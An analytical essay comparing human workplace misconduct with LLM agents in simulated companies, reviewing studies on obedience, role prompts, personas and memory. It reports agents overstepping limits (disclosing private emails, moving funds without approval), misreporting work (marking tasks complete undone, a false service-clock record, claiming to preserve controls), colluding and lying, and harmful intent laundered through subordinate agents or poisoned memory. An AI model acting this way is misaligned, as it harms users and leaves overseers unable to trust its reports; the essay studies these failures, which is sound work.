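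Milgram found that fewer people obeyed when the learner sat in the same room. No comparable experiment on agents seems to exist. An agent knows about a victim only through its context, so a "nearer" victim could only be one the prompt describes in more detail. The tax task, whose victim was a named charity, produced less cheating than the die rolls, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the charity. A proper test would keep the instruction the same and vary only what the agent reads about the person it will harm.

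### Orders to revise

Most orders at work are harmless, and the concern with these is whether deference makes the work better or worse. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of agents write business reports on 43 laptops, using product details and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. In the hierarchical version, the manager could reject an agent's work and order a revision, at most twice per report. In the flat version, the manager could only comment and pass the work on. For each laptop, both versions used the same models in the same roles.

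A panel of five language models scored the flat teams' reports slightly higher, for example 4.72 against 4.62 out of 5 for usefulness. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that models process. Their reports were no longer than the flat teams' but contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Almost every report from both kinds of team gave the laptops' specifications correctly, so a manager would have had little to correct there.

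The extra hedging appeared when the manager ordered revisions. The hierarchical writer's first draft hedged about as much as the flat team's report, but its second draft had about two more hedges per thousand words. The typical revision kept 88% of the earlier text. The writer mostly left its analysis alone and softened the claims. In the 11 runs where the manager never sent anything back, the hierarchical reports scored no worse than the flat ones.

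An employee might hedge after criticism to protect herself. These agents faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, so Agachan and colleagues attribute the compliance to the models themselves and think a writer agent tends to comply with criticism it cannot check. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of deference, because the flat teams never revised anything and the comparison is therefore between ordered revision and no revision. A writer agent that revised on a colleague's suggestion might have hedged just as much.

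The extra hedging could also be justified, if the first draft claimed too much. The lower scores are evidence against this, but the judges were language models, and two people who read 20 pairs of reports hardly agreed on which report in each pair was better. Agachan and colleagues recommend that revisions be triggered by a failed check, such as an unsupported claim or a missing section, rather than by the manager's opinion. They have not yet tested this rule, but it would give the writer something definite to correct.

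### Orders whose harm is hard to see

Trained deference can reasonably be seen as a form of obedience, but people and models seem to balk at different orders, which suggests that the two aren't equivalent. Models comply somewhat more with superiors, they need no threat, and many will cheat when told to. They followed dishonest instructions about dice and taxes far more often than people did. But the models in the study by Vijjini and colleagues refused about nine in ten openly unsafe requests, while most of Milgram's men went on to the last switch despite the learner's protests.

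That comparison is loose, because answering an unsafe question is a different act from hurting a man in the next room. Nobody has given people and current agents the same series of orders, from harmless to plainly cruel. But the pattern is what the training described above would produce, because instruction tuning covers every kind of order, while refusal training covers the kinds of harm that developers thought of and a model can recognise.

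The most dangerous orders would then be those that look routine. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of these requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked obviously suspicious, such as handing over their configuration files. The paper notes that people, too, break norms more easily when the harm is not obvious.

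An agent is less likely than a person to notice a suspicious instruction because it has only its context to go on. A clerk who receives new bank details for a supplier may remember speaking to that supplier last week, whereas a controller agent sees an ordinary request to update a record. Another agent can also remove the warning signs before passing an instruction on. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that subordinate agents often fully carried out instructions derived from hazardous tasks after the agent above them had removed the harmful intent from the wording, although some of the reworded instructions may have been harmless.

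Making the problem visible does not always stop an agent from complying. The purchasing assistants had the regulation in their context and usually mentioned it, but broke it anyway. Whether a model refuses may depend on whether the instruction resembles the harms that developers train models to refuse, such as weapons and malware. Buying printer toner from an uncertified supplier does not resemble them, and much corporate wrongdoing, including unauthorised accounts and backdated invoices, looks like office work.

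A general appeal to ethics is a poor safeguard for a finance agent. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still cheated in most cases after such an appeal, while a ban on the specific act, placed right after the order, worked on all four. An operator could similarly ban the agent from paying into newly changed bank details until a person has phoned the supplier. Having the payment software block such transfers would be safer still, since the block works even when the agent detects nothing wrong with the order.

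## Job roles and personas

An experienced finance controller needs few orders because she already knows what the job expects of her. She trained for it, sat beside someone who did it, and learned which rules her colleagues follow and which they ignore. If the firm is corrupt, she usually discovers this gradually, and each small compromise makes the next one easier to accept. But she also had an identity before she took the job and still has a life outside it, where a friend may tell her that what she is describing sounds like fraud.

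An agent takes on a job when an operator adds text to its context. The role prompts in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) give each agent personal details such as a name, an email address and an education, along with goals, responsibilities and constraints. One prompt makes the model Chief Product Officer of a company called PriGen. Such a role takes effect with the model's next output and ends when the operator deletes the text. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues that an agent can therefore switch from architect to analyst without the retraining a person would need.

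### What a role prompt changes

Adding a role prompt *r* to a task *x* changes the model's probability of an output *y* from *π*(*y* | *x*) to *π*(*y* | *r*, *x*). The word "controller" makes the model more likely to write and decide as controllers do in its training text. This effect is added to the character the model already has from post-training.

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, looked for this effect inside two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote prompts for six roles, including a corporate lawyer, a professor of corporate law and a cashier. Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 of them from its own field. For each question, the researchers recorded the model's internal activations *h* and computed, in essence,

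role vector = average of [*h*(role prompt, question) − *h*(default prompt, question)]

The subtraction removes whatever comes from the question. The vectors were nearly the same across 30 repeated runs. The vectors for the lawyer and the law professor, roles that involve much the same legal knowledge, were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama, so a role prompt evidently adds more than subject matter. When the researchers removed the prompt and added the vector to Qwen's activations instead, the share of answers that a judge model scored as coherent and fully in role rose from 9.3% to 32.0%. In Llama, the gain was at most 7 percentage points.

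The role showed mainly in answers about its own field. With the role prompt, Qwen was fully in role in 80.0% of those answers and 25.6% of others. Over 30-turn conversations, the average score for staying in role also fell, from 2.37 to 2.19 out of 3 in Qwen and from 2.44 to 2.11 in Llama. These are small declines in small models that used no tools, but a new employee would grow into the role over time.

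An agent can also answer like a committee chair without doing a chair's duties. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, gave eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, senior jobs modelled on real institutions. In one, agents decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, a job that requires weighing the reviewers' arguments and not just counting votes. The agents received three vague reviews that opposed the conference's historical decision and one specific review that supported it. When the prompt gave only a title and a task, the agents sided with the vague majority in 48% of decisions. This was 17 percentage points higher than the rate at which the same models disagreed with the conference when they saw only the paper.

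Adding a short list of duties to the prompt cut the 48% to 28% and removed the excess, but it also reduced agreement with a majority that had argued its case well, from 99% to 91%. Results for the other jobs were mixed. Agents acting as judges repeated a planted factual error in only 2.9% of rulings, since they could check it against the record. Agents writing up evidence for a parliamentary committee omitted both of a witness's stated limitations from 20–65% of the claims they cited, depending on the model. A job title seems to get an agent to reproduce the form of the work more reliably than the judgement a person develops by doing it.

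Role text can also have unintended effects. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) gave agents 23 personas unrelated to their tasks, including some professions, and the agents' performance changed, sometimes in line with human stereotypes. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), two models rated an act as more or less wrong depending on the occupation the conversation suggested for the user. Agents in an AI organisation usually see the sender's title on every message, so titles might similarly affect how they judge requests, though nobody has tested this.

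### The character underneath the job

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training produces something like an author who can write many different characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short companion post, adds that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company would not know how to train it away.

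Marks and colleagues' best evidence is that the effects of narrow training spread beyond the task. Researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, and found that it also expressed wishes to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when they trained it on essentially the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code. Flawed code suggests a malicious author if nobody requested it, but an obedient one if the user did. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they accept that much heavier post-training could give a model goals that belong to no character.

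Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located this character inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles and compared its activations. The main dimension of difference ran from ghosts, bards and tricksters at one end to consultants, reviewers and analysts at the other, with the default assistant close to the consultants. Pushing two base models, which had no post-training, towards the consultant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. The assistant's character therefore seems to come partly from helpful professionals in the training text. Office jobs are similar to these professional roles, which is a reason to expect the character to persist when a model is assigned one.

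Much of the evidence suggests that a model keeps its identity as an AI assistant when it is given a job role. When Lu and colleagues assigned jobs such as lawyer or debugger, the models typically did the work while still identifying themselves as AI. A Qwen model in the role of an economist named the laboratory that had built it when asked where it came from. It claimed to have been born in São Paulo only after the researchers steered its activations away from those typical of the assistant. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona at first complied with more harmful requests than models without one, but the gap narrowed as the conversation went on.

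The trained character can even affect text that isn't the assistant's to write. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Claude would get a probability problem if the coin landed heads and would have to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the model before post-training mostly gave the two outcomes about equal odds.

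There is also good evidence that the character gives way. Lu and colleagues used prompts that told the models to be someone likely to help with a harmful request, such as an extremist. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3–88.5% of these requests, compared with 0.5–4.5% when they got the bare question. They also drifted without any role prompt, mostly in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or about the model's own nature. To find out whether distance from the assistant end contributed to the harm, the researchers limited it. At several layers of the model, they replaced the activations *h* with

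*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the direction towards the assistant, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activations lie in that direction, and *τ* is a minimum. The formula raises this measure to *τ* when it is lower and otherwise leaves the activations unchanged. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability. Distance from the assistant doesn't fully determine how harmful a role is, since the angel and demon roles lie about equally far from it but the model gives more harmful answers as the demon.

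These models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have been working on the problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained its model on questions meant to make it abandon its identity, to keep it an AI assistant whatever the prompt. Drift may in any case be a poor explanation for misconduct in an office. In the study by Lu and colleagues, a model's position depended mostly on the latest message, and requests for a specific piece of work kept it close to its default. Most messages in an AI organisation are requests of this kind, so an agent that falsifies a record is probably still behaving like a helpful assistant trying to finish a job.

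### Imported scripts

A role prompt can also produce behaviour that its author never mentioned. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* gives the example of a prompt that asks for an email from "a burnt out employee", and notes that such prompting works surprisingly well but is not stable. The resulting email may sound cynical and apologise for late work, though the model isn't tired. Similarly, a model prompted to act as a ruthless chief executive has learned from novels, memoirs and court reports in which such people pressure suppliers and hide bad news. If the model does the same, it is reproducing that pattern without the greed or fear that caused it in people.

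It is hard to prove that an act came from a script. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise profits while running a business, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Crooked businessmen in books behave like this, but these acts also raise profits, so an agent that had worked out how to meet its target might do the same. A clearer example is a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. The promise served no goal, and imitation of a human shopkeeper explains it well. To test whether the executive is following a script, a researcher could keep the profit target and change the job title. The researcher would also have to remove the word "ruthless", because it is close to an instruction, like the persona sentences in Bose's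 trials.

Role prompts do not reproduce people precisely. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) prompted models to act as chief executives with particular moral values. When given one value at a time, the virtual executives showed some features of real executives' moral reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs, and only respect for authority had a consistent effect. A full profile of values gave steadier results that were closer to the human data, though weaker.

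Roles can also produce good conduct. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) tells a model that it is also a mother and a school principal and must not answer against the values of those roles. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. But the name "Safety Monitor" is nearly an instruction to refuse. Earlier studies summarised in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) also found that bad personas make models considerably more toxic, while good ones protect them only a little. An operator therefore can't assume that an "honest" controller will cancel out a "ruthless" chief executive.

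Some patterns appear even when the prompts say little about character. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online retailer whose staff all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each role definition listed only the data the agent was responsible for and the decisions it could propose. The chief executive rejected 29% of proposals on restocking and logistics but only 13% of quality-incident proposals, which cost little to approve. Nobody had told it to guard the money, but its caution could be ordinary good sense as easily as a stereotype of stingy bosses.

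In another case, the supply lead asked the demand lead to pause 19 listings for sold-out products. The demand lead sent long replies full of data, paused nothing, and marked the task complete. Zeng and colleagues call this evasive. A person who did this would seem to be dodging a chore while saving face. The agent may have imitated that kind of office correspondence or lost track of the request among the figures, and one case is not enough to tell which.

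### The Helios simulation

Rohit Krishnan's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (2026), published on his site Strange Loop Canon, examines whether individually honest agents can still produce a dishonest organisation. He simulated a fictional maintenance company, Helios Field Services, in *VEI*, which reproduces a company's email, chat, tickets and other software. The company's five named agents were an operations lead, a finance controller, a customer-service lead, an engineering lead and a risk and compliance officer. An important customer, Clearwater Medical, suffered an outage, and evidence about the cause arrived over several rounds.

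The cause involved a decision to hold back an approval. The finance controller left this decision out of a line about "release timing". The engineering lead read that line and wrote about the order of the release without mentioning a hold. The operations lead then read the engineering line and changed the work order to "monitoring". Each entry was defensible given the agent's job. In round five, all five agents saw the decisive evidence, but their next five write-ups kept to the earlier story.

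The official record also stayed wrong. Under its service agreement, Helios owed Clearwater a credit and a review if an outage lasted past a set limit, and a clock in Helios's systems tracked the time. The outage had passed that limit, but the record showed the clock as stopped, and an auditor who queried the billing system would have seen the same false information. Pressure from the leadership made no difference. When Krishnan gave the same scenario, with the same random seeds, to a single agent, the record did not drift.

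Krishnan suspects that the agents prefer their own narratives and will not go beyond the job descriptions in their prompts. In *Homo Agenticus*, he calls agents "role-absorbed", meaning that they can do an assigned job well while ignoring the institution around it. On this view, the agents failed to correct the clock because they were thoroughly trained to follow instructions, and none of their instructions covered it.

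The experiment is informal, and Krishnan names neither the models nor the number of runs. In *Can we build a management flight simulator?*, he says the simulator is at an early stage. He also searched for a setting in which the failure appeared. When the scenario looked like a test of whether the agents would lie about the cause, they stayed cautious. When the evidence was too visible, they kept the record accurate, and when they all shared one document, they behaved like a group editing a single note. Helios therefore shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often.

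The comparison with a single agent doesn't isolate the effect of the job descriptions either, because a single agent also doesn't rely on colleagues' summaries and can use all the software itself. Loss of information between agents could explain how the false story formed. It is a weaker explanation for what happened after round five, when every agent had the evidence, although some may not have had access to the clock.

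One of the failed settings supports Krishnan's explanation better than the main result does. He discarded some early versions because their prompts coached the agents towards the truth by telling them to read carefully and revise stale explanations. If a sentence like that is enough to prevent the drift, the agents were able to correct the record and only needed to be told to. A proper test would run the five agents with their job titles, without them, and with the titles plus a duty to correct any record they find to be wrong.

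MiniCorp reports mixed evidence on how narrowly agents keep to their jobs. Of 30,248 work items, only 11% came from agents' own plans for the week, while 31% came from colleagues' messages and 58% was unfinished work from the week before, some of which may have begun as an agent's own idea. In one run, the supply lead noticed that six listings were switched off although the goods were in stock. It could not switch them on, so it wrote to the demand lead, who did. The demand lead had the same data but had planned its week around something else.

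The agents also started rewriting product titles, without being asked, to match what customers searched for. Weekly sales of one charger rose from 91 to 189 after its title was changed. This was initiative by ordinary standards, though it stayed within the job of selling. When Zeng and colleagues tested the company with ten kinds of problems, such as a supplier shipping defective goods, the agents took the right action in 11 of 20 runs.

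Krishnan's contrast between agents and people gives people too much credit. The auditors at Wells Fargo also kept to their own task and left the business to examine the causes of misconduct. No study has put human teams through the Helios outage, so no one knows whether they would have corrected the clock.

### Whether a persona replaces socialisation

A socialised employee and a role-prompted agent both do what the role suggests without having to decide each time, and both can leave out an awkward fact because it seems to be somebody else's business. The resulting behaviour looks similar, but in the agent a different mechanism has replaced the human one.

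Role prompting only partly resembles socialisation, which teaches a newcomer how a particular firm works. A Wells Fargo recruit learned which tricks her own branch tolerated. An agent prompted to act as a controller draws on text about controllers in general, so it starts out knowing how the profession generally behaves but not the firm's own habits, unless someone writes them into its context. The agent also loses the role as soon as its prompt changes, whereas a recruit kept what she had learned when she changed branches.

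The trained assistant character partly serves as the self that a person has outside work, because it existed before the job and can object. But developers probably did not train it to recognise a misleading service clock as a harm, and it has no friend outside the job to talk to about its work. An operator could provide a substitute for that outside view by giving the official record to an agent that holds none of the company's other jobs. Krishnan suggests something like this, an agent that would "keep the state", but he has not tested it.

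Role-prompted agents should be easier to reform than a human firm. When Wells Fargo abolished its sales goals, it still had managers who had spent years learning to meet them. An operator can remove a bad instruction from an agent's role in a minute, though a dishonest operator can add one just as fast. A human recruit who meets a corrupt practice in her first week may still find it strange and say so, but an agent whose prompt describes the practice as routine has no experience of the job without it.

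## Resentment, rationalisation and normalisation over time

An employee who joins an honest firm can become dishonest over the years. If a manager humiliates her or passes her over unfairly, she may retaliate by working badly or leaking documents. If she feels guilty about something she has done, she may find an excuse that makes it easier to do again. She may also break a small rule, see no harm come of it, and gradually stop thinking of it as a rule.

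Psychologists study retaliation as part of counterproductive work behaviour, voluntary conduct that harms an employer or colleagues. A widely used checklist divides this behaviour into theft, sabotage, deliberately poor work, withdrawal (such as turning up late) and abuse of others. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) summarises research linking this behaviour to abusive supervision, a sense of injustice and a belief in paying back bad treatment.

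The best-known case of slow acceptance comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found damage to rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, which is close to what Ashforth and Anand call institutionalisation.

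An agent has only text to work with, but that may be enough to produce much of the retaliation, excuse-making and gradual acceptance of misconduct seen in people. In people, retaliation seems to depend on a grievance they feel and remember, excuse-making on a guilty conscience, and gradual acceptance on standards that shift with experience.

### Supervisors, peers and memories in Workerville

Luo and colleagues wrote 210 tasks, such as screening job applicants' data or auditing accounts during a software release. They ran each task in 16 versions on six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run lasted five steps, during which the agent could read files, send messages and use tools in a simulated workplace. Each task offered a safe way to do the job and a risky one.

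Across the versions, the supervisor, the other agents and the agent's stored memory could each be a positive, neutral or adverse influence on the agent. A simulated user played the supervisor. Adverse agents described shortcuts as efficient and normal. Adverse memory contained grievances, conspiracy stories, or accounts of earlier teams that had acted first and dealt with approvals afterwards.

Language-model judges then checked each run's record for unauthorised disclosure, destructive operations such as moving funds without approval, and work that was poor or falsely reported as complete. Their verdicts matched human labels in 95–98% of test cases.

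When all three influences were neutral, agents took at least one of these harmful actions in 26.7% of runs. Replacing a supportive supervisor with an adverse one raised the rate by 42.7 percentage points. The same change in peers raised it by 39.8 points, and in memory by 33.5. The rate rose for all six models, but by very different amounts. Replacing a neutral supervisor with an adverse one raised GPT-5.2's rate from 30.0% to 74.8%, but Tencent's HY-3's only from 12.9% to 21.4%.

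The table gives the average rate of unauthorised disclosure across the six models for ten of the versions.

| Supervisor | Peers | Memory | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | 16.5% |
| Supportive | Neutral | Neutral | 5.3% |
| Adverse | Neutral | Neutral | 51.7% |
| Neutral | Protective | Neutral | 2.4% |
| Neutral | Adverse | Neutral | 23.4% |
| Neutral | Neutral | Positive | 3.7% |
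| Neutral | Neutral | Adverse | 40.9% |
| Supportive | Neutral | Adverse | 45.5% |
| Neutral | Protective | Adverse | 59.6% |
| Supportive | Protective | Adverse | 55.5% |

Across all runs, disclosure rose from 16.5% with no adverse influence to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three. The fall also appears when the researchers compare the same models on the same tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model whose disclosure did not fall. We would expect someone with more grounds for resentment to do more harm. Luo and colleagues suggest that another bad influence adds little once the context is full of them. Alternatively, three influences pushing towards the same obvious misconduct may have made some models suspect an attack or a test, but the researchers did not check for this.

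Each model ran each version of a task only once, so individual percentages could change if the runs were repeated. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning in every model except Gemini. Reasoning before answering removed most of the effect of group labels in experiments by Soffer and colleagues, so agents that reason might also be less sensitive to their surroundings in these tasks.

### Abuse or instructions

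Luo and colleagues liken the adverse supervisor's effect on agents to how people respond to abusive supervision. But their adverse supervisor also asks the agent to act harmfully. In one task, it tells the agent to run a disclosure shortcut immediately, switch to another if that fails, and fill in the reasons later. Supportive supervisors ask for approvals and reversible steps. The 42.7-point difference therefore reflects whether the agent was told to be careful or reckless, and trained deference could explain all of it.

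Retaliation would also look different, because a mistreated employee harms her manager by doing something he does not want, whereas these agents mostly did what the supervisor had asked.

Poor work, the measure closest to retaliation because few supervisors ask for it, rose by 34.7 points. However, an agent that spends its five steps on a shortcut has little chance of finishing the job. In one run with a neutral supervisor and adverse peers, the model Qwen-3.5-Plus used the same disclosure shortcut at every step. It sent out non-public material and moved money to a temporary address, while claiming in its messages that it was preserving controls. It never delivered its assigned package, so the judges marked the run as poor work too, although nobody had mistreated the agent.

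A cleaner experiment would vary the supervisor's treatment of the agent separately from the request. One supervisor would insult the agent and blame it unfairly but ask only for ordinary, careful work. Another would be courteous and ask for the unsafe act. If agents caused harm only when asked to, whatever the tone, instruction-following would explain the harm. If insulted agents did worse work for a supervisor who wanted it done well, that would be evidence of something like retaliation. The notes in the adverse memory would also need to be tested separately, because a note that the supervisor is a liar could affect the agent quite differently from a note that earlier teams skipped approval.

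The influence of peers partly supports the instruction-following explanation. Adding protective peers to an adverse supervisor reduced the overall rate by only 5.8 points, and in only three of the six models, as one would expect if models are trained to put a user's instructions above messages from other agents. But when the supervisor asked for care and the peers recommended shortcuts, destructive operations rose by 38.9 points compared with the supportive supervisor alone. The peers said the shortcuts would protect the user, so the agents may have thought they were helping the supervisor.

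The oddest result was that adding a supportive supervisor and protective peers to an adverse memory raised the overall rate by 14.5 points. Luo and colleagues argue that human resentment cannot explain this, since good treatment should calm a resentful employee or at least not make her worse. That is a little too strong, because a person who believes in a conspiracy may see friendliness as part of the plot. Still, we would not usually expect good treatment to make a resentful person worse, and an agent with no feelings about its colleagues needs another explanation.

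In the table, protective peers appear to have contributed most to the increase in disclosure. Their warnings against emergency disclosures and overrides may have drawn attention to shortcuts that the memory described as normal. The warnings worked very well when the memory was neutral, so this explanation requires them to backfire only when the memory presented shortcuts as normal.

The difference may also come from the design. The researchers describe conspiracy stories in one version, attacks on the supervisor in another and general "memory poisoning" in a third, so the adverse notes may have differed between versions. The comparison also covers only about 70% of the possible model-task pairs. Among those pairs, disclosure rose from 42.4% to 52.0%, which is smaller than the increase in the table's averages. I would want the result replicated with identical notes before basing a theory on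 it.

### Excuses without guilt

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for harm they do. They may use a euphemism, claim a higher purpose, compare the act with something worse, play down the damage, or blame the victim or a superior. The Wells Fargo managers who called unused accounts "slippage" were using a euphemism. *Directed Social Regard* (2026), which presents a method for detecting such attitudes in online text, lists ascribing blame and justifying harm among the signs in Bandura's theory.

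Models can easily write such excuses, but an excuse may serve to persuade somebody else. *PRISON* (2025), a study of criminal potential in language models, counts a response as moral disengagement only if it shifts responsibility and the model's written thoughts state that purpose. A calculated defence would meet that standard even without any guilt.

An excuse can also influence what an agent does later, even if it doesn't ease guilt, because whatever the agent writes may become part of its context. Suppose an agent acting as a finance controller pays an invoice before delivery and notes that this supplier is always reliable. When the next invoice arrives, the note looks like an established fact, and the agent is more likely to pay early again.

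*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026, unfinished manuscript) provides some evidence for this effect. In a simulation based on court records, the small model Gemma 3 12B played a silver trader at Deutsche Bank, and a trader at UBS, another bank, asked it for help moving the price. When the UBS trader asked in neutral words, the agent traded in the requested direction 5% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the UBS trader stressed the losses both banks would suffer, and to 33% when the trader also made the agent responsible for preventing them.

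Margolin then took saved decisions from runs in which a second bank had backed UBS's requests, and rewrote the agent's earlier chat replies without changing its trades. Replacing all the replies with scripted agreement made the next order 14.6 percentage points more likely to match what UBS wanted. Replacing only the refusals, with replies from runs where the agent had complied, raised the probability by 3.5 points. Adding the corresponding change in internal activity directly to the model moved it by no more than 0.7 points. The words in the record therefore seem to matter more than any lasting internal state they produce.

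These replies expressed agreement, not excuses. A researcher could test the effect of excuses by keeping the agent's past actions in the context and deleting only the justifications it gave for them. If misconduct then fell, operators could store an agent's justifications where supervisors can read them but the agent cannot.

Whether the agent names the misconduct also seems to matter. At the six requests to move the price, it never mentioned manipulation, collusion or similar misconduct in the 55 cases where it went along. It did so in 21% of the cases where it declined. But when Margolin asked directly whether the request was market manipulation, the probability of "yes" was almost the same before trades where the agent went along (16.2%) and trades where it did not (15.7%). The agent may have avoided the word because it was going to trade, as a person might avoid an uncomfortable word,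 or it may have traded because nothing in its reasoning had raised the problem.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) is the closest test of euphemism. Zeng and Rudzicz offered twelve models a secret advantage in two games, either a private channel to one other player or private strategic hints. When the offer described the tool as secret and unfair, ten models accepted at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the offer still promised private, exclusive access but didn't mention unfairness or working against others, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49%.

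This resembles the effect of a euphemism, but the managers at Wells Fargo knew what "slippage" meant, whereas the neutral offer gave the models less information about the harm, so they may have failed to recognise it. In another version, Zeng and Rudzicz removed only the explicit description of the advantage as unfair. Claude still refused both tools, while Qwen still refused the channel but accepted the hints 86% of the time. A proper test of euphemism would state the same consequences in every version and change only the name of the act.

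Most of the models accepted the unfair advantage without euphemism. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged that the tool was unfair but accepted it because it would help to win. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, it accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still always accepted the channel. A person who calls something unfair and does it anyway usually feels some pressure to explain themselves, whereas GPT-4.1 could state the objection without being any less likely to act.

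The models may have thought such tools were acceptable in a game, especially since the game's designer was offering them. Wording still matters outside games. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that social framing alone can shift models' moral judgements, including in harmful directions. In the experiment by Zeng and Rudzicz, acceptance fell to 16% or less in all the larger models when the offer raised ethical concerns. An operator could describe the possible harm in a tool's instructions, since an agent may not infer it from a neutral description.

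### How discussion changes moral judgement

People often work out their justifications together, and groups are more willing than individuals to accept harm to one person for the benefit of many. Psychologists disagree about why. One explanation is that sharing the decision reduces stress and negative emotions. A 2025 study by Rokosz and colleagues instead found that groups give more weight to consequences than individuals do, but respect moral rules just as much.

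Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, looked for the same shift in six models. Each model rated how acceptable actions in moral dilemmas were on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. The copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds, tried to agree, and then gave private ratings.

After discussion, all six models became more accepting of direct harm, such as pushing one person to his death to save five, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Across the models, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level in these dilemmas by about 1.8 (a log-odds effect of 0.594). Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas where the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch.

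The models presumably had no stress to relieve, so something other than emotion must have produced this result. It is less clear whether they also weigh consequences differently from people. The paper's abstract concludes that they do, but when the researchers combined the models' results, the shift was significant only where the beneficial action broke no moral rule. The researchers describe this pattern as similar to the human one.

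GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only when a beneficial action broke a rule, while Llama 3.3 groups became more accepting even of some actions with worse outcomes. The shift in ratings is well supported, but the explanations for it are not, because the detailed results are hard to rely on. The text reports that equal concern for everyone's welfare rose across the models combined, yet the table shows negative changes for five of the six.

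The experiment also doesn't show whether the shift requires a group. The groups argued for six rounds, while a model on its own gave its rating without any. A useful control would have one model reconsider its own argument six times. If its ratings rose as much as the groups' did, the cause would be accumulated text rather than the presence of colleagues, as Hu and Qu found for most of the conformity in their experiments.

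Accepting harm for a greater good is sometimes right, so it is not always a rationalisation. The practical concern is that an operator may test one agent, find its judgement acceptable, and then deploy three copies that talk each other into a different judgement.

### Stored memory in place of habit

Agents in Margolin's simulation broke rules less readily as time went on, the opposite of what should happen if small violations were becoming normal to them. When UBS stressed losses, with or without blame, agents went along with 75% and 80% of its first two requests, but rarely with later ones. Every run used the same order of requests, so the later ones may have been harder to join. The agents kept agreeing with UBS in words after they had mostly stopped trading with it.

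The agents' earlier conversation still had a strong effect. With neutral wording throughout, the average probability of an order in UBS's direction was 18.3%. Changing only the latest request to one of the four other framings raised it to between 24.6% and 29.7%. Keeping the latest request neutral but using one of those framings in the earlier messages raised it to between 33.5% and 44.5%. Earlier messages can therefore influence how an agent responds to a request that contains no pressure.

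When Margolin gave the agent the real Deutsche Bank trader's replies as if they were its own, verbal agreement on days without trading rose from 15% to as much as 39%, but trades did not change significantly. Margolin takes this to mean that a record in the agent's own voice has an effect that a human trader's record does not. The comparison is weak, because the test with the trader's replies could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, so it could have missed an effect the size of the 14.6 points found with the agent's own rewritten replies.

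Workerville found that stored notes can strongly influence disclosure. When the supervisor was supportive, adding adverse notes raised disclosure from 4.1% to 43.8% on the tasks with results for both conditions. When peers were protective, adding them raised disclosure from 2.5% to 56.2%. Positive notes about caution and proper procedure reduced average disclosure from 16.5% to 3.7% when the other influences were neutral.

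The researchers wrote these notes into memory, so the agents had not developed bad habits of their own. An experiment on normalisation would have to start with an empty memory and give each agent repeated chances to break a small rule, such as paying an invoice a day before approval. Some agents would keep their notes between sessions and others would not. If violations grew only among the agents that kept their notes, the growth would come from memory, as it comes from habit in people.

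A reset would then undo much of the damage. Clearing the context removes the conversation, including the agent's past agreements and excuses. Deleting stored notes removes the precedents and grievances in them, along with any useful lessons. But neither changes the model's parameters, so an agent that broke the rule because of its training may do so again straight away. A reset also leaves altered files, closed tickets and anything other agents have written down in place.

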